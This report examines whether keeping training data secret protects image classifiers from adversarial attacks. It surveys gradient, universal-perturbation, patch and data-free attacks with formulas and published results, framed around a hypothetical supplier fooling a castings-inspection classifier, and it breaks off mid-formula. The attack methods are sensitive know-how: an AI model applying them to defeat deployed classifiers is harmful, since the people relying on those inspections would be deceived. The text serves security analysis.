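# Whether keeping training data secret protects image classifiers against adversarial attacks

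## What an attacker needs to know, and what a secret training set hides

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one category from a fixed list. Manufacturers use classifiers to find defective parts, and carmakers use them to read traffic signs. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) reported that a small, computed change to a picture could make a classifier choose the wrong category. The paper reported finding such a change for every picture tested, usually one that a person could hardly see. Researchers call this kind of change an adversarial perturbation.

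Many of the attacks that followed used pictures from the classifier's training set, the labelled photographs from which it had learned. A developer who reads those papers may hope that keeping the training photographs secret would deprive an attacker of something the attack needs. Whether that is true depends on what the attacker uses the photographs for.

### From pixels to a label

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel. The classifier passes these numbers through layers, whose arrangement is called the architecture. The layers multiply and add the numbers using many coefficients called weights, and produce one score for each category. The classifier then converts the scores into probabilities and labels the photograph with the most probable category.

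Training is the search for good weights. The developer feeds in labelled photographs and computes a loss, a number that is large when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability. The developer then uses calculus to find the gradient, which is how fast the loss would rise if each weight increased slightly. The developer adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. As Richards, Nguyen and colleagues explain in *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap* (2021), an attacker uses the same method but keeps the weights fixed, computing the gradient with respect to the pixels and changing the pixels to raise the loss.

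The simplest recipe, the fast gradient sign method, comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

$$\eta = \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the photograph, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the weights, $J$ the loss and $\eta$ the perturbation. Each pixel value moves up or down by $\epsilon$, depending on the sign of the gradient.

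Goodfellow and colleagues explain why such small movements matter using a classifier with only one layer, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixel values. If there are $n$ values and the weights have average size $m$, the perturbation shifts the score by $\epsilon m n$. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 150,528 values, the weights have size 0.01, and $\epsilon$ is 0.007, about the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. The score then moves by more than 10, which multiplies the odds by over 30,000 in a two-category logistic classifier. Random noise of the same strength would typically move the score by about 0.03, because its positive and negative effects mostly cancel. On a standard set of handwritten digits, with a much larger $\epsilon$ of 0.25, the method raised a simple classifier's error rate to 99.9%.

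The formula uses one photograph, its label and the weights, but not the training set. An attacker who has the weights does not need the developer's photographs to alter one particular picture, so keeping those photographs secret does not hinder the attack.

### Targeted, universal and printed attacks

Training images matter once the attacker wants something more ambitious. Suppose a company buys metal castings and inspects them with a classifier. Its staff took 12,000 photographs on the company's own line and labelled each casting as sound, cracked, porous or misshapen. Nobody outside the company has seen the photographs. One supplier, whose income depends on how many castings pass, wants the cracked ones to pass too.

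An attack is untargeted if any wrong label will do, and targeted if the attacker needs a specific one. The supplier needs a targeted attack, because a cracked casting labeled "porous" would still be sent back. The two methods differ only slightly. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes an untargeted attacker who adds the sign of the gradient to raise the loss on the true label, and a targeted attacker who subtracts it to lower the loss on the chosen label.

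A harder problem for the supplier is that the photograph does not exist yet. The company will take it later, at an angle and in a light that the supplier cannot foresee. This calls for a universal perturbation, one change that works on most pictures. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, defined it as a pattern $v$, no larger than a set limit $\xi$, that changes the label on at least a share $1-\delta$ of natural images:

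$$\|v\|_p \le \xi, \qquad \mathbb{P}_{x\sim\mu}\big(\hat k(x+v) \ne \hat k(x)\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

where $\hat k(x)$ is the label that the classifier gives to picture $x$ and $\mu$ is the distribution from which the pictures come. Their algorithm starts with an empty pattern and goes through a pile of sample images. Whenever the current pattern fails to change a label, the algorithm finds the smallest extra push that would change it, adds the push to the pattern, and trims the result back to the size limit.

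The sample held 10,000 images from the training set of ImageNet, a public collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The finished patterns changed the labels of 78% to 94% of 50,000 images outside the sample, depending on which of six networks was attacked. With a sample of only 500 images, fewer than one per category, a pattern still changed over 30% of the labels on one network, GoogLeNet. The sample images help the attacker by standing in for pictures the attacker cannot see in advance, but even a modest number makes the attack partly effective.

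Those percentages are fooling ratios, which count every picture whose label changes, including pictures the classifier had already mislabeled. Other papers measure success differently, and an attack success rate means little unless the reader knows which measure was used. Richards and colleagues subtract the classifier's accuracy under attack from its accuracy before the attack. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack*, define a targeted fooling ratio that counts only pictures moved to the one chosen label, which is a much harder standard to meet.

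There remains the matter of delivery. A faint pattern over a whole photograph suits someone who can edit the image file, and the supplier cannot, because the camera belongs to the customer. A sticker on the casting is more realistic. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, gave up on invisibility altogether and computed a small, garish image to print and place in the scene. They chose the patch $\hat p$ by solving

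$$\hat p = \arg\max_p \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim X,\; t\sim T,\; l\sim L}\big[\log \Pr(\hat y \mid A(p,x,l,t))\big]$$

The operator $A$ takes the patch $p$, applies a transformation $t$ such as a rotation or a change of scale, and pastes it onto the picture $x$ at location $l$. $\Pr(\hat y \mid \cdot)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the attacker's chosen label $\hat y$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over many pictures, transformations and locations. The attacker's computer picks a random picture, pastes the patch somewhere at a random angle and size, works out which changes to the patch's pixels would raise the probability of $\hat y$, makes those changes, and repeats the process with another random picture. In the best-known demonstration, a network labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. When the patch was placed beside the banana as a sticker,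 the network labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence.

### Where the training images enter

The patch formula uses pictures only as the $x$ taken from $X$. Brown and colleagues call $X$ "a training set of images", meaning the images used to train the patch, not the classifier. In their experiments, $X$ held random ImageNet images and the networks under attack were also trained on ImageNet, but this was for convenience and the formula does not require it. $X$ supplies backgrounds so that the patch does not come to depend on any one of them. The supplier could fill it with phone pictures of castings on a bench. Researchers have since devised data-free attacks that use no training images.

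The developer's private photographs also affect the attack indirectly, through $\Pr$. This probability is the output of the target model, the classifier the attacker wants to fool, which was trained on those photographs. An attacker who has the target's weights can compute the patch on the target itself. One who lacks them must compute it on another network, called a surrogate model, and hope for transfer, meaning that a patch that works against the surrogate also works against the target. A surrogate trained on quite different pictures may be a poor stand-in, so keeping the training set secret could plausibly hinder the attack in this case.

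Brown and colleagues trained a patch on four networks and tested whether it transferred to a fifth. All five had been trained on ImageNet, so the test hid the fifth network's weights but not its training data, and it doesn't show what effect a private training set would have had. Richards and colleagues found the same assumption of shared training data throughout the research on transfer, and asked in what realistic circumstances an attacker would know nothing about the model yet have its exact training data.

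### Four things a developer might be keeping secret

"Our training data is confidential" can mean several things, and they are not equally hard to get around.

At a minimum, keeping training data secret means that outsiders cannot open the image files. Nobody outside the castings company can see the 12,000 photographs or learn which castings they show, but the supplier makes those castings and can photograph a few thousand more. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on models whose internals the attacker cannot see, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) compare the attacker's data with the developer's by distribution, which they consider more fundamental than the particular files. They count a fresh sample from the same source as complete overlap, just as they count the original files. In *Towards Lightweight Black-Box Attacks against Deep Neural Networks*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argue that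 withholding the originals becomes meaningless if an attacker can gather as many suitable images as the developer used, because the attacker can then train a similar model.

The company hides more if it also keeps the source of its images secret, including which camera, lighting and plants it used and how the staff chose the castings. A surrogate trained on the supplier's phone pictures may then rely on different details than the company's classifier does. Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023), in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, met this problem when they tried to test the commercial classifiers of large technology firms and had no idea what data to train a surrogate on. They therefore treated the dataset's source as an unknown, and built pairs of datasets for the same task, one from Google image search and one from Bing. They treated the balance of the classes as a separate unknown. The company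 may have a thousand sound castings for every cracked one, or may have evened out the numbers before training, and an outsider cannot tell which. Secrecy hides less about a traffic-sign classifier in all these respects, because anyone can photograph the signs on public roads even if the developer locks up its own photographs.

An attacker also needs a list of categories to train a surrogate, and the classifier's real list may be secret. The supplier can guess that there is a label "sound", but not whether the company distinguishes four kinds of defect or forty. Richards and colleagues give the example of a hospital that estimates patients' pain from their faces. A patient seeking drugs could collect face photographs but could hardly know the hospital's exact labels, because medicine uses so many definitions of pain. Traffic sign categories are hardly secret, since governments publish them.

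Finally, an attacker may know which pretrained backbone the classifier uses. A company with 12,000 photographs would probably not train a network from scratch. It would take one that somebody else had trained on a large, often public, collection and fine-tune it, which means training it further on the company's own pictures. Much of what the finished classifier computes then derives from data that were never secret. Richards and colleagues observe that companies often discuss their model types but rarely share labelled data. They let their attacker use the target's architecture because so many developers build on the same few backbones, such as ResNet. Suya and colleagues add that an attacker who downloads a model trained on data similar to the target's benefits from that similarity without obtaining any images. If the castings company names its backbone in a brochure, it gives attackers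 useful information even if its photographs stay secret.

### What different attackers hold

Secrecy of the data is also separate from secrecy of the weights. The inspection camera needs the weights to run, so every unit the company installs contains them, while the training photographs can stay on a server at head office. Conversely, a firm can train on a public dataset and keep the weights secret. Suya and colleagues mention an intermediate arrangement in which the model sits on the attacker's own machine inside an encrypted enclave, so the attacker can run as many pictures through it as he likes without seeing the weights.

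*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's terminology, defines a white-box attacker as one who knows everything, including the training data. An attacker who has the model and its parameters but not the data is one kind of "gray-box" attacker. For this report's question, it is more useful to call anyone with the weights white-box and to record separately whether they have the data, as the table does.

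| Attacker | Weights | Architecture | Training images | Similar images | Queries to the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box, public data | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unlimited, on own copy |
| White-box, secret data | Yes | Yes | No | Often | Unlimited, on own copy |
| Black-box, with queries | No | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Yes |
| Black-box, surrogate only | No | Known or guessed | Often, in published tests | Often | No |
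| No-box | No | No | No | A few at most | No |

The second row isolates the effect of secret training data, because the attacker has everything else. In the rows below it, the attacker also lacks the model's weights, so an attack could fail for that reason just as easily as for lack of the training images.

Queries, in which an attacker sends the target a picture and sees the answer, partly undo the secrecy of the training data. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) describes an attacker who creates synthetic pictures, has the target label them, and trains a surrogate on the results, with no knowledge of the original training set. Richards and colleagues point out that each answer carries a little information about the data behind the model. The castings supplier gets this kind of information more slowly, but without extra effort, each time a rejected batch comes back.

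Papers use "no-box" to mean different things. *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs* (2020) gives the attacker at most some tens of images from the same problem domain, and no model pretrained on the large-scale training data. *Adversarial Example Games* (Bose, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) uses "NoBox" for an attacker who cannot send queries but knows the target's model family and has a dataset similar to its training data, possibly from the same distribution. That attacker belongs one row above the no-box row in the table, and a success under those conditions is not evidence that an attacker without similar images would succeed.

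All of these attackers target a model that has already been trained. Vassilev and colleagues place poisoning, in which someone inserts or alters training images before or during training, at the training stage, so it is outside the question here. A confidential training set may well matter for poisoning, but because of who can change the data rather than who can read it.

Published research covers the cases in the table unevenly. Suya and colleagues sorted 164 black-box attacks by what the attacker had. In the most common setting, the attacker made no queries but had either data that completely matched the target's or a downloaded surrogate trained on such data. They found no attack designed for someone with many images from a source that overlaps only partly with the target's, or not at all, although they consider this perhaps the most relevant case in practice. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*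 (2026), which applies the categories of Alecci and colleagues to programs that detect faked images, also assumes that real attackers rarely share the defender's data distribution. Many of the high success rates in this literature were therefore achieved by attackers who already had what the castings company is trying to hide.

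## Three views on whether secrecy protects

In most published attacks, the attacker had the target's training data or something close to it, so people can draw opposite lessons from the same papers. The castings company may conclude that keeping its photographs private makes it fairly safe. A critic may answer that researchers used training images only because they were available, and that the attacks would work without them. A middle position, close to official advice in the United Kingdom, is that a company should keep its data secret because this makes an attacker's job harder, but should not call the classifier more robust as a result.

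### Secrecy as a barrier

The argument for secrecy is that it forces an attacker to guess. Without the target model's weights, the attacker must train a surrogate model, and may choose the wrong images, categories or number of images per category. Alecci and colleagues sort attacks into eight cases, according to whether the surrogate's data source, class balance and architecture match the target's. They point out that an attacker without access to the target does not know which case applies.

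The categories may be especially hard to guess. Richards and colleagues give the example of antivirus companies, which sort malicious programs into families. Each company has its own list, which keeps changing as new families appear. Companies also try out new categories in hidden test versions of their products. Clarifai, which sells image recognition, disclosed only a minimum number of categories for many of its models.

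Richards and colleagues also assume that the attacker gets one chance, because a failed attack alerts the defender. Such an attacker cares about the odds of a bad result as well as the average result. Let $G$ be what the supplier gains if enough cracked castings pass, $L$ what he loses if the company catches him, and $p$ his chance of success. The attack is worth trying only if $pG > (1-p)L$, which means

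$$p > \frac{L}{G+L}$$

If exposure would cost him nine times what success would earn, $p$ must be above 0.9.

Suppose the supplier needs at least 30% of his cracked castings to pass (all figures here are invented). With the company's photographs, he could make a patch that works on an average of 40% of the castings, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. With his own phone pictures, the average is still 40%, but the standard deviation is 20 points. If the results follow a bell curve, the first patch reaches 30% about 98 times in 100, and the second only about 69 times. He would use the first patch but not the second, so secrecy would deter him without lowering his patch's average success rate.

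This protection would also require little extra effort from the company. Richards and colleagues note that organisations in medicine and biometrics already guard their data closely, for privacy or competitive advantage.

Neither Richards and colleagues nor Alecci and colleagues recommend secrecy as a defence; both were criticising how researchers test attacks. Richards and colleagues found that sharing less data with the target did not consistently lower an attack's success. They stress that this uncertainty also hampers defenders, who cannot tell how exposed their classifier is. They designed an attack that gives the attacker a dependable estimate of its minimum success, and they want defenders to do more research on defences with proofs. Alecci and colleagues did find that attacks weakened when the surrogate's training differed from the target's, but they tested only two-way choices, such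 as cats against dogs, and warn that their conclusions may not extend to classifiers with more categories.

The assumption that the supplier gets only one try may also be wrong. A sticker costs almost nothing to print, and a failed one may look like a stray label. If he can put one on a casting every month without raising suspicion, he can find out which design works, and the argument from uncertainty becomes much weaker.

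### Secrecy as no protection

The opposite view is that secrecy does not protect a classifier, because networks trained on different images learn some of the same features. A network that sorts castings and a network that sorts animals both have to pick out edges, textures and shapes. If an attack works by disrupting these shared features, an attacker can develop it on the animal network without seeing any images of castings.

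Huan, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Free Adversarial Perturbations for Practical Black-Box Attack*, add a reason to expect a close resemblance. Developers often fine-tune the same public network. Huan and colleagues suppose that each score the finished classifier produces, before conversion to a probability, is roughly a weighted sum of the scores that the public network would give the same picture. Write $t(x)$ for the public network's scores on picture $x$, $f(x)$ for the private classifier's scores, and $W$ for the unknown table of weightings. Then

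$$f(x) \approx W\,t(x), \qquad f(x') - f(x) \approx W\,\big(t(x') - t(x)\big)$$

where $x'$ is the picture after the attacker has altered it. Anyone can download the public network and search for an $x'$ that makes $t(x') - t(x)$ large. The private classifier's scores will then usually move too, unless $W$ happens to cancel the change. The attacker needs neither $W$ nor the private photographs, and need not even know how many categories the private classifier has.

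Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *A data independent approach to generate adversarial patches*, extend the argument to printed patches. They make these patches without any knowledge of the training data and target the features inside the network. They add that people could make such patches in advance and share them widely. Someone without expertise could then use a patch by printing a file that someone else had made.

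Huan and colleagues write that attackers can hardly obtain a target's training data, and Zhou and colleagues call it unreasonable to expect them to. Both groups therefore accept the premise of the case for secrecy, which is why they looked for attacks that don't need the data. *Carpet-bombing patch* (2022) describes a patch made with images from an unrelated dataset, and rests on a similar premise, that a real attacker would more often have the model than its data. This is true of the castings company, whose cameras contain the weights but not the photographs, so by keeping the photographs secret it would be guarding what an attacker can most easily do without.

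Huan and colleagues conclude that current models remain at risk from attackers who cannot get the training data. This is weaker than saying that secrecy makes no difference. Suppose a patch made without the company's training photographs got 30% of cracked castings through, and one made with them got 80% through. The classifier would be at risk either way, but secrecy would have kept half of the cracked castings out of the customer's machines. To show that secrecy gives no protection, a researcher has to run comparable attacks with and without the data and find that they succeed about equally often.

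### Can a training set serve as a key?

Critics of secrecy can also appeal to a rule that the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs proposed in an 1883 essay on military ciphers. He argued that a cipher system should cause its users no trouble if it fell into enemy hands. Only the key should need to stay secret, and users should be able to change it whenever they liked. An army cannot hide the design of a cipher machine for long, because too many people know how it works. It also cannot redesign the machine after every capture, but it can choose a new key in minutes.

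Under Kerckhoffs's principle, the castings company should assume that the supplier knows the architecture, the backbone and the training procedure. The company's only remaining secret is its set of 12,000 photographs, which would have to serve as the key.

The training photographs are hard to replace. If they leaked, the company would have to take and label thousands more, retrain the classifier and update every camera. Even then it might gain little, because the new photographs would show the same products under the same lights, which Suya and colleagues would count as complete overlap. A surrogate that the supplier had trained on the stolen photographs would probably be about as useful for attacking the new classifier as the old one. To make the stolen photographs useless, the company would have to change what the cameras capture, for instance by changing the lighting.

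An approximate copy is also useful to the attacker. A surrogate trained on roughly similar castings may be roughly right, and that may be enough to make a patch, whereas with a good modern cipher, a key that is wrong in one digit produces gibberish. A 128-bit key has about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ possible values, so its user can work out how long a search would take, but the company has no such figure for its photographs.

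Finally, a classifier's weights are a product of its secret training images, whereas a sound cipher can encrypt millions of messages without exposing its key. The UK government's National Cyber Security Centre tells developers in its *Machine learning principles* that a model "is a representation of the data on which it was trained", and warns that attackers can use a model to infer information about that data. In membership inference, for example, the attacker works out whether a particular picture was in the training set, and in model inversion he tries to reconstruct training pictures. Anyone who takes an inspection camera apart therefore has some information about the secret training data, along with the weights, which matter more for the attack.

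A training set is a poor key on all these counts, but it does not follow that the company should publish it. Kerckhoffs's principle is about what a defender may rely on, so an army can follow it and still lock up its cipher machines. Someone who favours secrecy could add that cryptographers can be strict because they have ciphers that stay secure after publication. A developer without a comparable defence against printed patches may reasonably want whatever help secrecy gives.

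### Secrecy as a cost to the attacker

The third view is that secrecy is worth having but does not count as robustness, which is the classifier's ability to keep giving the correct label when someone alters the picture within stated limits. If a certain sticker makes the classifier pass a cracked casting, it will do so whether the sticker's maker used the company's photographs, his own or luck. Keeping the photographs secret affects who is likely to find the sticker and how long the search takes, but not how the classifier responds to it.

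The NCSC's advice supports the first half of this view. Its *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022) warns that information about training data, among other things, can help an attacker. The later *Machine learning principles* repeats the warning and says that protecting information about a model "will help strengthen the barrier to entry against an attacker".

The NCSC's claim about a barrier to entry is modest. In economics, the term means the costs a newcomer must meet before competing, and a newcomer with enough money or patience can meet them. The NCSC says that discretion will "help" but gives no figure for how much, and it says elsewhere in the same document that nobody can guarantee complete security against attackers. It also asks developers to weigh the risk of publishing against the benefits, which include better security across the industry. The rule that secrecy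 should never count as robustness goes further than the NCSC's wording, and the support for it comes from Kerckhoffs.

The third view has the company assess the classifier as if the data had leaked, and treat any extra difficulty for outsiders as a bonus. A manager might object that this rule throws away useful information. If outsiders succeed 20% of the time and insiders 80%, then secrecy stops many attacks, and a company that ignores this may spend money on a defence it does not need. But the 20% depends on what the attackers know, which the company does not control. One former employee with a copy of the photographs could quickly raise the figure to 80%, and the company might not find out. The company could hire testers to attack the classifier using only public pictures, but the result would apply only to attackers who know as little as those testers.

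### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement comes down to five questions that experiments can address.

1. Does an attacker need images at all? If a patch computed from the weights alone works as well as one computed with training images, secret photographs do nothing to stop an attacker who has the weights. The comparison with ordinary patches is what counts. According to *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (2022), a survey, the patch of Zhou and colleagues was not superior to the original adversarial patch when the attacker had the weights, although Zhou and colleagues report that it beat existing methods when the attacker did not.

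2. Do attacks survive a change of training data? This matters to an attacker who lacks the weights and has to use a surrogate. For secrecy to be a barrier that a developer can plan around, success should fall by a large amount when the surrogate's data differ from the target's, and it should do so reliably. A large average fall with wide variation might still put off a cautious attacker with one chance, but it would not stop one who can afford to fail.

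3. Does a public backbone give the secret away? The NCSC warned in 2022 that a developer whose parent model is publicly known is helping anyone who wants to attack by transfer. If Huan and colleagues are right about the link between the two sets of scores, a company can hide every photograph it took and still expose most of what an attacker needs. The company could keep the name of the backbone secret too, but only a few are in wide use, and an attacker can try them all.

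4. Do queries replace data? The argument from uncertainty assumes that the attacker sees no answers from the target. Huan and colleagues set query attacks aside as impractical because they need thousands of queries. Richards and colleagues consider them realistic, though not against a model that a company uses only internally or one that gives no direct feedback. If a few hundred queries are enough to train a good surrogate, secret data will protect a public service much less than a camera inside a factory.

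5. What happens to real systems? Most of the evidence comes from classifiers that researchers trained themselves, on data they chose. Commercial systems hide more. Google's Cloud Vision service, as Huan and colleagues describe it, gives scores only for its top few categories, so an outsider cannot even count the rest. On the other hand, Alecci and colleagues found attacks easier to transfer on tasks where the classifiers were less accurate, and they observe that classifiers in everyday use are often far from perfect.

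## Making patches and universal perturbations without training images

Suppose the supplier gets hold of a discarded inspection camera and copies the classifier's weights from it. He now has the classifier but not the castings company's 12,000 photographs. To make a sticker that works on pictures not yet taken, an attacker usually computes it on a large sample of existing pictures. Since 2017, researchers have found several ways to do this without a sample, or to use something other than the developer's images.

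### Overloading the layers

Each layer of a network turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, called activations. Most of the networks in this research are convolutional, meaning their layers slide small filters across the picture. An activation is large where the picture contains whatever the filter responds to, such as an edge at a certain angle. *Fast Feature Fool* (2017) introduced a way to compute a universal perturbation from activations alone. The attacker feeds the network only the pattern, without a photograph, and adjusts it until the activations at many layers are as large as possible. He hopes that when he adds the pattern to a photograph, the activations it causes will overwhelm those caused by the photograph.

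Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu (2018), in *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, improved the method and used this loss:

$$\text{Loss} = -\log\left(\prod_{i=1}^{K}\|l_i(\delta)\|_2\right), \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty < \xi$$

Here $\delta$ is the pattern, and $l_i(\delta)$ is the list of activations at layer $i$ when the network receives only the pattern. $K$ is the number of layers included, and $\|\cdot\|_2$ is the length of a list, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The condition on the right keeps every pixel change below $\xi$, which is 10 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Because of the minus sign, lowering the loss raises the logarithm of the product. *Fast Feature Fool* used each layer's average activation instead of the length.

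If a network has three layers whose activations have lengths 2, 5 and 10, the product is 100 and its natural logarithm is 4.6. Doubling any one length doubles the product and adds 0.69 to the logarithm. If the attacker maximised the sum of the lengths instead, doubling the third would add 10 and doubling the first only 2, so the search would favour layers that produce large numbers. With the product, neglecting one layer greatly lowers the score. If the first length fell from 2 to 0.02, the product would fall to 1 and its logarithm to zero. Mopuri and colleagues tried other ways of combining the layers, including the sum, and found that the product gave stronger patterns.

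The program starts with random noise, holds the weights fixed and repeatedly adjusts the pattern's pixels along the gradient. Before long most of the pixels reach the limit of 10, and further adjustments have no effect. The program then halves every pixel's value, which keeps the pattern's design but gives the pixels room to change again.

The procedure still uses some photographs. To decide when to stop, Mopuri and colleagues tested the pattern at intervals on 1,000 pictures from Pascal VOC, a public collection unrelated to the networks' training set. An attacker could easily find similar pictures. In a stronger version of the attack, they computed the pattern on top of random noise as bright as a photograph, because a pattern that overloads a network on its own may have less effect when added to a real picture. They gave the noise the same average as the training images. This average is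 a minor fact about the secret data, and developers often store it with the weights because the software has to subtract it from every picture.

The table gives the fooling rates, in per cent, on 50,000 ImageNet pictures. The attacker had each network's weights, and any change in the predicted label counted as fooling the network.

| Network | Random noise | Pattern computed alone | Computed over noise | Computed over training images | Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, with training images |
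|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 12.9 | 84.9 | 87.0 | 91.5 | 93.1 |
| VGG-F | 12.6 | 86.0 | 91.8 | 92.6 | 93.8 |
| GoogLeNet | 10.3 | 58.6 | 71.4 | 83.5 | 78.5 |
| VGG-16 | 8.6 | 45.5 | 63.1 | 77.8 | 77.8 |
| VGG-19 | 8.4 | 40.7 | 64.7 | 75.5 | 80.8 |
| ResNet-152 | 9.0 | 29.8 | 37.3 | 66.7 | 84.0 |

Switching from averages to lengths did little by itself, while the noise helped much more. On VGG-16, the pattern from *Fast Feature Fool* had reached 47%, slightly more than the newer pattern reached without the noise.

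On CaffeNet and VGG-F, which have eight layers each, an attacker without training images came within about six points of the best attack that used them. On ResNet-152, which has 152 layers, the attacker fell 47 points short. In 2018, a developer with a network like ResNet-152 could reasonably have said that keeping the training images secret still gave some protection, even against someone who had stolen the weights.

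Mopuri and colleagues also checked whether the patterns worked as intended. In VGG-16, the pattern disturbed the activations more at each successive layer. At the input to the last layer, which produces the scores, random noise caused a relative shift of only 0.0006. The shift was 0.87 for the pattern computed alone, 1.14 for the one computed with noise and 3.17 for the one computed with training images, and the fooling rates rose in the same order. This is only one network, but it suggests that training images strengthen the same effect rather than add a different one.

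### Making the network supply the pictures

Random noise can match a photograph's brightness but lacks its content. *Ask, Acquire, and Attack* (2018) describes a way to extract some of that content from a network's weights. The attacker starts with noise and adjusts it until the network gives a high score to a chosen category. The result, called a class impression, may not look like anything to a person. The attacker then uses many class impressions to train a second network that produces universal perturbations. *Mining Data Impressions from Deep Models* (2021) used related synthetic images to attack small classifiers of handwritten digits, clothing and tiny photographs.

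*Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior* (Lee, Song and Son, 2025) lists results for several such methods on five ImageNet networks. Class impressions achieved an average fooling rate of 74%, against 71% for the method of Mopuri and colleagues. The gap was wider on ResNet-152, at 61% against 46%. However, the paper gives the older method a rate of 90% on VGG-16, where Mopuri and colleagues had reported 63%. The exact copy of the network or the attack settings presumably matter a good deal, so comparisons within one paper are safer than comparisons between papers.

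Lee and colleagues argue that pictures made from a network's outputs fit that network too closely, so the resulting perturbations transfer poorly to other networks. They found another source of pictures in the perturbation itself. When they gave an unfinished perturbation to the network DenseNet-121, it labelled the whole image "safe" (the strongbox kind). It labelled enlarged pieces of the perturbation "brain coral", "puck" and "slot", as if they came from a photograph of many different objects.

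Their program uses this while computing the pattern. At each step it adds the current pattern to random noise, cuts ten random pieces from the result, and enlarges each piece to full size. It rotates, rescales or shuffles the pieces and attacks them in place of photographs. It then changes the pattern to increase the activations across the layers, much as Mopuri and colleagues did. The program also compares the network's probabilities for each piece with and without the pattern, and gives more weight to pieces whose probabilities hardly change, because the pattern does not yet disturb them.

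Lee and colleagues compared the result with two recent attacks, SGA-UAP and AT-UAP-S, that use ImageNet images. The table gives the fooling rates, in per cent, when the attacker had the target network's weights.

| Network | No training images (Lee and colleagues) | SGA-UAP, with images | AT-UAP-S, with images |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 91.8 | 97.4 | 97.0 |
| VGG-16 | 96.3 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| VGG-19 | 94.7 | 97.7 | 97.6 |
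| ResNet-152 | 85.7 | 94.0 | 91.5 |
| GoogLeNet | 81.4 | 92.1 | 90.8 |
| Average | 90.0 | 95.9 | 94.9 |

The attacks that used images did better on every network, but by much less than in 2018. On ResNet-152 the gap was 8 percentage points rather than 47. A classifier that mislabels 86% of its pictures is not much better than one that mislabels 94%, so withholding the images would have done very little to protect the developer of any of these five networks.

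This attack also depended on some training data, because Lee and colleagues chose several of its settings by testing them on 1,000 images from ImageNet's training set. An attacker without access to the training data could not do this. The attack seems to depend on the data only slightly, since they report that performance stayed stable across most other values.

A larger gap in the evidence is that all five networks are convolutional and date from 2015 or earlier. Many newer classifiers are vision transformers, which divide an image into small squares and relate them to one another through a mechanism called attention. Lee and colleagues' attack on one of these, DeiT3, changed only 9.5% of the labels even though they had access to its weights. Random noise changed about the same share on the older networks. On ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network of similar age to DeiT3, their attack changed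 87%.

These experiments do not show that the missing images caused the failure on DeiT3. Lee and colleagues believe that universal perturbations made with training images also have trouble with transformers, although they did not test one on DeiT3. Oddly, the pattern they computed on DeiT3 failed there but changed 43% of the labels on the five older networks. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (2025) reports high success against attention-based networks with a method designed for them. That method needs no knowledge of the target's task, but this does not mean it needs no images. For transformers, it therefore remains unclear how much training images would help an attacker who has the weights.

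### A patch computed on a black background

The supplier needs a sticker, not a pattern over the whole photograph. In *A data independent approach to generate adversarial patches*, Zhou and colleagues adapted the overloading method to printed patches and called the result DiAP. They begin with an untargeted patch:

$$p_{nt} = \arg\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{l\sim L,\; t\sim T}\left[\log\prod_{i=1}^{K}\big\|L_i\big(A(p, I_z, l, t)\big)\big\|_2\right]$$

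The operator $A$ pastes in the patch, as in Brown and colleagues' formula, and $L_i$ gives the activations at layer $i$. The picture $I_z$ is black, with every pixel value zero, so the activations come from the patch. At each of 800 steps, the program pastes the patch onto this picture at a random position, rotation and size, then changes the patch's pixels to increase the logarithm. The random placement stops the patch from depending on any one position.

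Zhou and colleagues tested the patches on five networks with public weights, all trained on ImageNet: Inception-V3, ResNet-50, Xception, VGG-16 and VGG-19. They used 1,000 ImageNet pictures that every network labelled correctly without a patch, so any wrong label came from adding the patch. They pasted the patches at random places, rotated by up to 45 degrees, at 13 sizes between 1% and 50% of the picture.

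They tested patches in three settings. In the first, they computed a patch on one network and used it against that same network. In the second, they computed a single patch on all five networks together and used it against each of them. In the third, they computed a patch on four networks and tested it on the fifth, to imitate an attacker who doesn't have the target's weights. Patches covering 10% of the picture succeeded more than 70% of the time in all three settings, and more than 90% of the time in the first.

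These patches look like clusters of small circles, perhaps because a circle looks the same however it is rotated. The resulting labels match this appearance. For example, one patch made for VGG-16 caused it to label 97.1% of the test pictures "bubble".

The supplier needs the label "sound", so he needs a targeted patch. Zhou and colleagues compute one much as Brown and colleagues did, but over a different background instead of real photographs. At each step, the program pastes the finished untargeted patch somewhere on the black picture, then pastes the new patch somewhere on top, and changes the new patch to raise the probability of the chosen label:

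$$p_{t} = \arg\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{l\sim L,\; t\sim T}\big[\log \Pr\big(\hat y \mid A(p, I_{nt}, l, t)\big)\big], \qquad I_{nt} = A(p_{nt}, I_z, l, t)$$

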